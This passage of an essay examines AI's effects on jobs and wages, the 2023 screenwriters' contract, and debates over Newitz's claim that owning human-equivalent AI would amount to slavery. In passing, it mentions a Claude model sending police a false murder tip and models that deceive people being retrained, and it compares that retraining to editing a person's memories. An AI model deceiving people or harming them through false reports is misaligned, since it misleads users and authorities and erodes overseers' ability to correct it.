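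Then the investor-owned firm cuts its price by $30 per unit. It still makes $20 more on each unit than it did before the tool. The worker-owned firm has to match the cut or lose its customers, so its income falls by $3,000 a week and each member gets $700. If competition eventually forces the price down by the full $50, each member earns $500 for 20 hours.

| Illustration | People employed | Hours each | Weekly pay each | Labor cost per unit |
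|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 10 | 40 | $1,000 | $100 |
| Investor-owned, five dismissed | 5 | 40 | $1,000 | $50 |
| Worker-owned, hours halved | 10 | 20 | $1,000 | $100 |
| Worker-owned, price down $50 | 10 | 20 | $500 | $50 |

In the end both firms pay out $5,000 a week in wages, at the old rate of $25 an hour. The worker-owned firm spreads the loss over ten people by halving their hours, while the other dismisses five. Many people would prefer the first outcome. But owning their firm did not protect the workers' income from competition with a rival, and by then customers were getting the whole gain from the tool.

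Employment also depends on demand. If the lower price doubled sales to 200 units, both firms could employ all ten people full time. The worker-owned firm lets its members vote on their own hours, but it has no particular reason to hire an eleventh person, and a young applicant has no vote.

### The missing office jobs

In the United States, people on the outside seem to be losing most. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, published a report in November 2026 on white-collar jobs that never appeared. Irwin and Brown (2026) explain in *1m+ missing jobs* that the researchers extended the 2005 to 2019 growth trend to the present, which gave about 33.4 million jobs. The actual number was about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million, or roughly 4.5%. White-collar employment had fallen by about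 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

The researchers wrote that these workers were "not being hired in the first place" rather than being laid off. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. Across the whole economy, that share barely changed.

A gap between a trend line and actual figures doesn't show what caused it, and the researchers themselves named higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible reasons. The timing supports these explanations. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) reports that finance, information and business services had been losing jobs since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Few employers could have replaced anyone with it by then, so something else probably started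 the decline, even if AI has prolonged it. Similarly, Hill (2026) concludes in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* that newer research on graduates strengthens the evidence for AI's role but leaves the correction in tech hiring as part of the explanation.

A study from the investment firm Apollo is better designed to isolate the effect of AI. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) used records of how people use Claude to sort 321 occupations into high and low exposure to AI. They then used data from 2015 to 2025 to check whether the two groups diverged after 2023. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that hits all occupations equally, as a rise in interest rates roughly might. Edlich and Slok found no detectable effect on employment, but real wage growth in the high-exposure occupations declined by 6.7%,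 and by 10.7% in the lowest-paid quarter. Top earners showed no significant change.

Edlich and Slok suggest that firms are taking the gains from AI by holding down wages instead of cutting staff, which would be close to what Newitz expects of an ownership class. But the same result could arise where no employer has unusual power, because a tool that lets more people do a job well makes the skill less scarce and can lower what it earns. Edlich and Slok compare occupations by their use of AI, not by who owns the firms. To measure the effect of ownership, researchers would need to follow worker-owned and investor-owned firms that adopted the same tool at the same time.

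Even then the two causes would be hard to distinguish, because fewer job openings also give employers more power. Irwin and Brown quote an essay by Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, who wrote that "tighter job markets give workers options". He wants to spend some of the revenue from AI's productivity gains on creating jobs in caregiving, education and public services. This would give workers somewhere else to go, as rival web hosts did for GeoCities members, and would not require anyone to give up ownership of a firm.

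### What counts as output

The ten-worker example assumed that the tool doubled output. For programmers, whether AI does this depends on how you measure output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests, or proposed changes to the code, doubled per developer, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

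This is good evidence that the developers could meet the target without an obvious fall in quality. It doesn't show how much of the increase came from the tool, because the employer introduced the tool and ordered the increase at the same time. Developers told to double a number have reason to work longer or split one change into two.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, measured software releases and downloads as well as coding activity. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not keep pace. With a 30% gain, the ten workers in the example would each make 13 units, and the firm would need eight people rather than five to make its 100 units. An owner who counted pull requests and dismissed half the staff would soon be short of finished products. The owner's decision would cause this harm, although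 the owner would suffer from it too. The study gives only limited support to Newitz's remark on KQED that companies put LLMs where they hinder productivity, since releases still increased.

### The screenwriters' contract

Hollywood's writers tried to settle how AI would affect their jobs before it did. The Writers Guild of America went on strike on May 2, 2023, with AI as one of the main issues. The Week's *Screenwriters on strike* explained that writers feared studios would generate scripts with software and then hire people to polish them at the lower rate for "adapting" existing material. The studios' negotiators at first called any demand to regulate AI a nonstarter, according to The Nation's *AI and the Hollywood Writers' Strike*.

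According to the Goethe-Institut's *Pen vs. Code*, the union's leaders presented the dispute as man versus machine, as in *The Terminator*. Yet they addressed all their demands to studios. The Los Angeles Times headline *Your boss wants AI to replace you* (2023) was more accurate and closer to how Newitz would put it.

The strike ended that September. Under the new contract, AI-generated text did not count as source material, so a studio could not reduce a writer's pay or credit by supplying a machine-made draft. Studios had to tell writers when material they gave them came from AI. They could not require writers to use AI, though a writer could choose to with the studio's consent. The contract left open whether studios could train models on the writers' scripts, and the union reserved the right to challenge such training.

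Of all this evidence, the writers' contract comes closest to separating the effect of workers' power from the effect of technology. ChatGPT could write the same scripts before and after the deal, so the new rules came from the writers' ability to stop work. The studios' owners didn't change either. Workers can therefore gain some control over how an employer uses a machine without owning the machine or the company, a possibility that the ownership thesis, taken literally, leaves out.

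The deal also addressed part of the problem that the worker-owned firm faced. Because the major studios bargained together, none of them could undercut the others by paying less for rewriting machine-made drafts, though a producer outside the agreement still could. It is harder to tell whether the terms saved any jobs, since the television business was changing for other reasons and the contract did not require studios to commission scripts. Comparing these writers with others who use the same tools without a union contract would be more informative.

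## Machines as property: Newitz's comparison of AI companies with slavery

The screenwriters could go on strike, but the software that might have replaced them could not refuse to work. Newitz thinks this would be a grave wrong if the software were a person. They told KQED that the business model of most LLM companies "is to build people and then buy and sell them", and that "captains of industry" were trying to reinvent slavery. Newitz had made much the same case in the June 2025 issue of The Hypothesis, the one about the "ownership class". Put together and reworded as steps, the argument runs:

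1. AI companies say they are building minds equivalent to human minds.
2. Anything with such a mind would be a person.
3. The companies intend to own these minds and sell the work they do.
4. If the plan succeeded, the companies would therefore own people and sell their labor.

The conclusion depends on the companies succeeding, which Newitz doubts. Newitz told KQED they were "not convinced that the LLMs we have now are people", but wanted everyone to think about what would happen if that were wrong. In the podcast interview with Worthington, they said AGI was very unlikely to emerge from LLMs. Newitz takes the companies at their word to examine what they are promising, which would be ugly even if nobody could deliver it. Newitz said executives describe AGI both as a kind of god that will lead us out of our troubles and as a product to sell to governments and businesses.

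A company would dispute step 2. Newitz treats AGI as a "human equivalent consciousness", but a system could match human ability without feeling anything. Madrigal told Newitz he used to think that nothing could use language this well without being conscious, but no longer did. A company could likewise say that its own product uses language well without being conscious. Newitz wrote that "a lot of AI developers" claim to be creating a new form of personhood, but didn't name any.

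Newitz hasn't settled on a test for personhood either. In Lightspeed's 2017 interview *Annalee Newitz*, they said they would call a robot human-equivalent once it could make "emotional and ethical mistakes just like humans do". The Claude model that sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip might pass that test, though the tip is no evidence that it felt anything. The same year, in HuffPost's *The Price of Freedom*, Newitz worried about the opposite error, that a sentient AI might differ so much from us that we would miss the signs and keep using it, perhaps while it was in pain. Newitz's own sympathies are no guide, since they told KQED they could easily feel compassion for the studio microphone but saw less personhood in ChatGPT.

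Newitz's complaints about Twitter and AI investment suggest that a public owner would do better than a private one. But if the machines are people, nobody should own them, because even a public agency or a workers' cooperative that owned a person would be a slaveholder.

### "Autonomous"

Newitz's novel *Autonomous* is set in 2144, when blocs of countries have replaced nation-states. In 2018, Newitz told the physicist Sean Carroll on his podcast Mindscape that in this world "human rights have been superseded by property rights". One of the main characters, Paladin, is a military robot owned by the African Federation rather than by a company.

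In *Autonomous*, the law treats a robot as a person who starts life in debt. Whoever builds it may own it for up to ten years to recover the cost. The robot then receives an autonomy key, which Newitz compared in the Lightspeed interview to root access, the power to inspect and change everything on a computer. Until then, the owner can read and edit the robot's thoughts and memories. Newitz said in Recursor.TV's *Sci-fi Author Annalee Newitz* that this was a way of thinking about being property as a psychological experience. The ten-year limit is weak in practice, as the robot Paladin might wait twenty years for the key and would more likely die first.

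In Newitz's novel *Autonomous*, an argument about equality led to humans becoming property. Niall Harrison's review in Strange Horizons quotes the reasoning: "if human-equivalent beings could be indentured, why not humans themselves?" Courts agreed, and humans gained the "right" to sell themselves for a set period. In North America, people often have to do so because they must pay to live or work in a city, and those who can't pay must choose between indenture and death. Some poor families sell their toddlers to schools that train them to be submissive.

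In *A Political History of the Future*, the critic Abigail Nussbaum argues that creating a sentient underclass to do the work erases the distinction between people and machines. Owners justify enslaving robots by calling them machines, and then humans have to behave more like machines to compete. Her best example of the harm to free people is Zacuity, a drug that makes people enjoy work so much that some of them work themselves to death. Its manufacturer expects employers to value the extra productivity too much to complain.

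Newitz gave a general reason for this in New Books Network's *Annalee Newitz, "Autonomous" (Tor, 2017)*. Once we put a price on robots that we call human equivalents, they said, it becomes easy "to put a dollar value on human life", and everyone ends up enslaved. This conclusion depends on the novel's setting, where Newitz assumes that property already outranks everything else. A court that took equality seriously could free the robots instead, and a country with a working ban on slavery would have to. Nussbaum also suspects that the novel's economy wouldn't hold up if you tried to work it out. Desperate people would understandably sell themselves, but it is less clear why anyone would buy so many of them when robots are available.

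In the novel, humans became vulnerable because legislators gave robots human rights but still allowed them to be sold. Humans would have been safer if the law had kept treating robots as tools, and safer still if it had freed them.

### "Automatic Noodle"

Some robots in *Automatic Noodle* already have limited citizenship. The story is set in 2064, after California has won a war of independence in which many robots fought. In KQED's *Exploited Robots and a Commitment to Community Populate 2060's San Francisco*, Newitz explained that the new country gives limited citizenship to robots with "human-equivalent intelligence", but not to simpler machines with "puppy-grade" intelligence. Four robots wake up to find that the owners of the kitchen where they work have fled the country over a crypto scam. They decide to keep the place going as a noodle restaurant.

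The robots in Newitz's *Automatic Noodle* are free to work and to associate with each other, but they may not own property, run a business, form a union, vote or open a bank account. They need a legal loophole to run their restaurant. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Automatic Noodle*, they must also pay off their contracts or risk being "sold as chattel". Newitz modeled their position on California's treatment of immigrants, including the Chinese and Japanese laborers of the 19th century. Workers who may earn wages but may not own a business always have to work for someone who can, so ending slavery would not end the owners' advantage.

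Unofficial Hugo Book Club Blog's *Send Noodles* (2025) reads the ban on joining unions as an implied criticism of unions that depend on the law, because a government can tell such a union whom to exclude. Nobody could force the Industrial Workers of the World, a union founded on solidarity, to exclude anyone. Newitz has started a sequel called *Noodle Union* and told KQED that the title hints at what they have in mind.

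Neither book helps with step 2, because Newitz decided in advance that these robots were people. Newitz told Carroll that there was a "fantasy" at the heart of *Autonomous*, which assumes human-level AI. In the radio interview about the novella, they said talk about robots is often a metaphor for how we think about people who are different from us. The books are better evidence of what Newitz thinks happens to people whom the law only partly recognizes.

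### Doctorow on robot rights as a sales pitch

Cory Doctorow, a science fiction writer and technology critic, distrusts employers as much as Newitz does, but thinks that talk of robot rights helps them. In *"Rights for robots" and the AI slavery fantasy*, published on his blog Pluralistic in July 2026, he argues that employers buy AI because they dream of workers who never need a bathroom break and never call the boss's idea stupid. He holds that we owe moral consideration to people but not to machines, and that the only people who can be treated like machines are slaves. Anyone who argues about whether chatbots have rights is therefore already treating them as people. By his reasoning, chatbots that count as people but receive no consideration must be slaves, which is what AI salesmen want employers to believe.

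Doctorow doesn't mention Newitz, but Newitz did invite readers of the 2025 newsletter to see AI systems as people rather than instruments. Doctorow's argument skips a step, because asking whether a machine is a person doesn't make it one. A company would also sell fewer AI systems if it admitted that they might be entitled to wages and might quit. Doctorow is more convincing about loose talk of machines as people, which makes a chatbot sound more impressive without placing any obligation on its buyer. Newitz's claim that companies "build people" is conditional, but many people will hear it without the condition.

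Newitz's podcast co-host, Charlie Jane Anders, has a similar worry about fiction. In *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype* (2026), Anders asked the writer Ted Chiang how to write about sentient machines without feeding the belief that Silicon Valley is about to invent one. Chiang replied that no writer can guarantee readers will understand a story correctly, but he suggested, among other things, setting it somewhere that doesn't look like our immediate future. Newitz's *Automatic Noodle*, by contrast, takes place in San Francisco, within the lifetime of many of its readers.

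Doctorow also argues from precedent in an April post, Pluralistic's *Rights for robots* (2026). He had long accepted that respect for nonhuman things, even thanking Siri, makes people kinder to each other. Campaigners have used legal personhood to protect rivers and forests, for example. Then he heard the writer Michael Pollan compare personhood for chatbots to personhood for corporations, and changed his mind. American courts have treated corporations as persons for some purposes since the late 19th century. Unions, like corporations, have free speech, but an employer can keep organizers off its premises and make workers sit through meetings where consultants attack the union. Doctorow concluded that a chatbot is "definitely more like a corporation than it is like a watershed". Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) draws the same comparison.

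The precedent applies well to any right that an owner could use through the machine. If a company owned a chatbot that had free speech and could donate to candidates, the company would gain a second way to speak and donate. A right to quit, or not to be sold, works against the owner instead, and Paladin lacks those rights. Doctorow's warning also fits the plot of *Autonomous*, where the disaster follows from granting robots rights while leaving them owned.

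But freeing the robots might not be enough, because their manufacturer would still have chosen what they want. Paladin's software makes the robot feel devotion to its human partner. A company that could manufacture a million voters who were fond of it wouldn't need to own them. Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher whose work on bias Newitz praised in both 2017 interviews, rejects legal personhood for any artifact. In *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, Bryson (2026) says that nobody can build an artifact that is a human's peer, and stresses how quickly people could copy one. The first claim is hard to prove, but copying would be a problem even if that claim is wrong. Newitz presents the robots' lack of a vote as an injustice but doesn't say how an election would work if one side could manufacture voters.

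### Birhane and van Dijk on the people AI harms

In *Robot Rights?* (2020), the computer scientist Abeba Birhane and the design researcher Jelle van Dijk argue that robots are not the kind of thing anyone could enslave or set free: "One cannot dehumanize something that wasn't human to begin with." In their view, being human means living in a body among other people, and a machine is part of how humans do this, as a cane is for a blind person.

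Newitz compares abusing a robot with Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which volunteers believed they were hurting a man who was really an actor. The actor was unharmed, but some volunteers were traumatized. Someone who plays slave owner to a robot may likewise harm themselves, or society, without wronging the robot.

Birhane and van Dijk also object to lists that put robots beside slaves and women. They argue that the comparison demeans the humans, because we call it dehumanizing to use a person as a mere instrument, and a robot is the model of such an instrument. Newitz's Jim Crow comparison in the newsletter comes close to what they object to. Newitz could answer that the comparison is about the people asking the questions, who want the same things from both groups. That answer defends the newsletter's list of questions but not the slavery argument, which works only if the machine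 itself is a person.

Birhane and van Dijk's main complaint is that the debate draws attention away from people whom AI already harms. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, who uses a wheelchair, described how a delivery robot blocked her way to the sidewalk and trapped her in the road. Birhane and van Dijk write that asking whether a ban would violate the robot's rights "is like protecting the gun instead of the victim". They also discuss biased predictive policing, vacuum cleaners that map people's homes, and the badly paid workers who label images so that a machine seems to work on its own. They hold companies, engineers, policy makers and the public responsible, which is close to the ownership thesis but spreads the blame more widely.

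Birhane and van Dijk were writing before ChatGPT, but the later success of LLMs doesn't refute their argument, because it was about lived experience and not performance. Newitz told KQED that data centers are the bodies of these programs, and that they are usually in poorer regions where users never see the effects. But a building full of servers is very different from the embodied life that Birhane and van Dijk mean.

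Birhane and van Dijk's case is weaker where they say that wrongly doubting true AI does less harm than wrongly expecting it. That holds only if the machines can't suffer. If they can, companies might be running millions of copies that suffer. Birhane and van Dijk also don't show that people who think about robots think less about wheelchair users.

Newitz doesn't appear to have replied to Doctorow or to Birhane and van Dijk, but seems to agree with Birhane and van Dijk about priorities. As early as 2017, Newitz told HuffPost that keeping human biases out of AI might be a more important conversation than the one about sentience. They told Worthington that debates over AI are often a way of "displacing" the debates we want to have about how we treat humans, and that if AGI ever arrives, "we are going to treat it just as badly as we treat humans". Based on these remarks, Newitz could reply that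 better treatment of humans comes first and that the robots are mostly a way of getting people to think about it. That would answer much of the complaint about distraction, but Doctorow could still object that people learn from the stories to see software as a person.

### Free robots and human jobs

Sympathy for machines and sympathy for workers are compatible as long as somebody owns the machines. Suppose a worker costs $25 an hour, as in the earlier example, and an owned robot does the same job for $5 in power and repairs. The employer saves $20 an hour by replacing the worker. If the robot were a person who could demand wages or quit, the employer would save less and have less reason to switch. Chiang told Anders that it was "very hard to see how AI helps labor against capital". One way would be for robots to join strikes, and human workers would then have a selfish reason to let them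 into their unions.

Once the robots are free, their interests diverge from those of human workers. A robot that needs neither food nor a bedroom could accept $15 an hour and keep $10 after expenses. The employer would save $10 an hour, and the human would still be out of work. Nobody owns the robot, so a proponent of the ownership thesis can blame only the employer, who has merely hired the cheaper applicant.

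Newitz said the robots in *Automatic Noodle* are "not trying to take our jobs", but robots could displace workers without intending to. A better answer is that free robots would also spend their wages. Newitz told Carroll that the freed robots in *Autonomous* love to go shopping, and shops need staff, though the staff could also be robots. Giving robots and humans the same minimum wage would stop robots from undercutting humans on pay, but an employer might still prefer a robot that can work all night.

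There is also a conflict over control. In the HuffPost interview, Newitz discussed calls by Elon Musk and others for extreme limits on AI and said, "Call it preemptive enslavement if you want." Yet Christiano and others want some limits to protect against machines that learn the wrong goals, and workers need that protection as much as owners do. Developers retrain a model that deceives people, which would look a lot like editing Paladin's memories if the model were a person.

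Anyone who thinks today's LLMs are tools can accept the retraining, and Newitz's doubts about LLMs' personhood are compatible with that. The hard case would be a machine that was probably a person and probably dangerous. Newitz told Worthington that if robots like those in the novella existed, Newitz would be working with them in the "robot resistance", but those robots only want to sell noodles, so they don't present the hard case.
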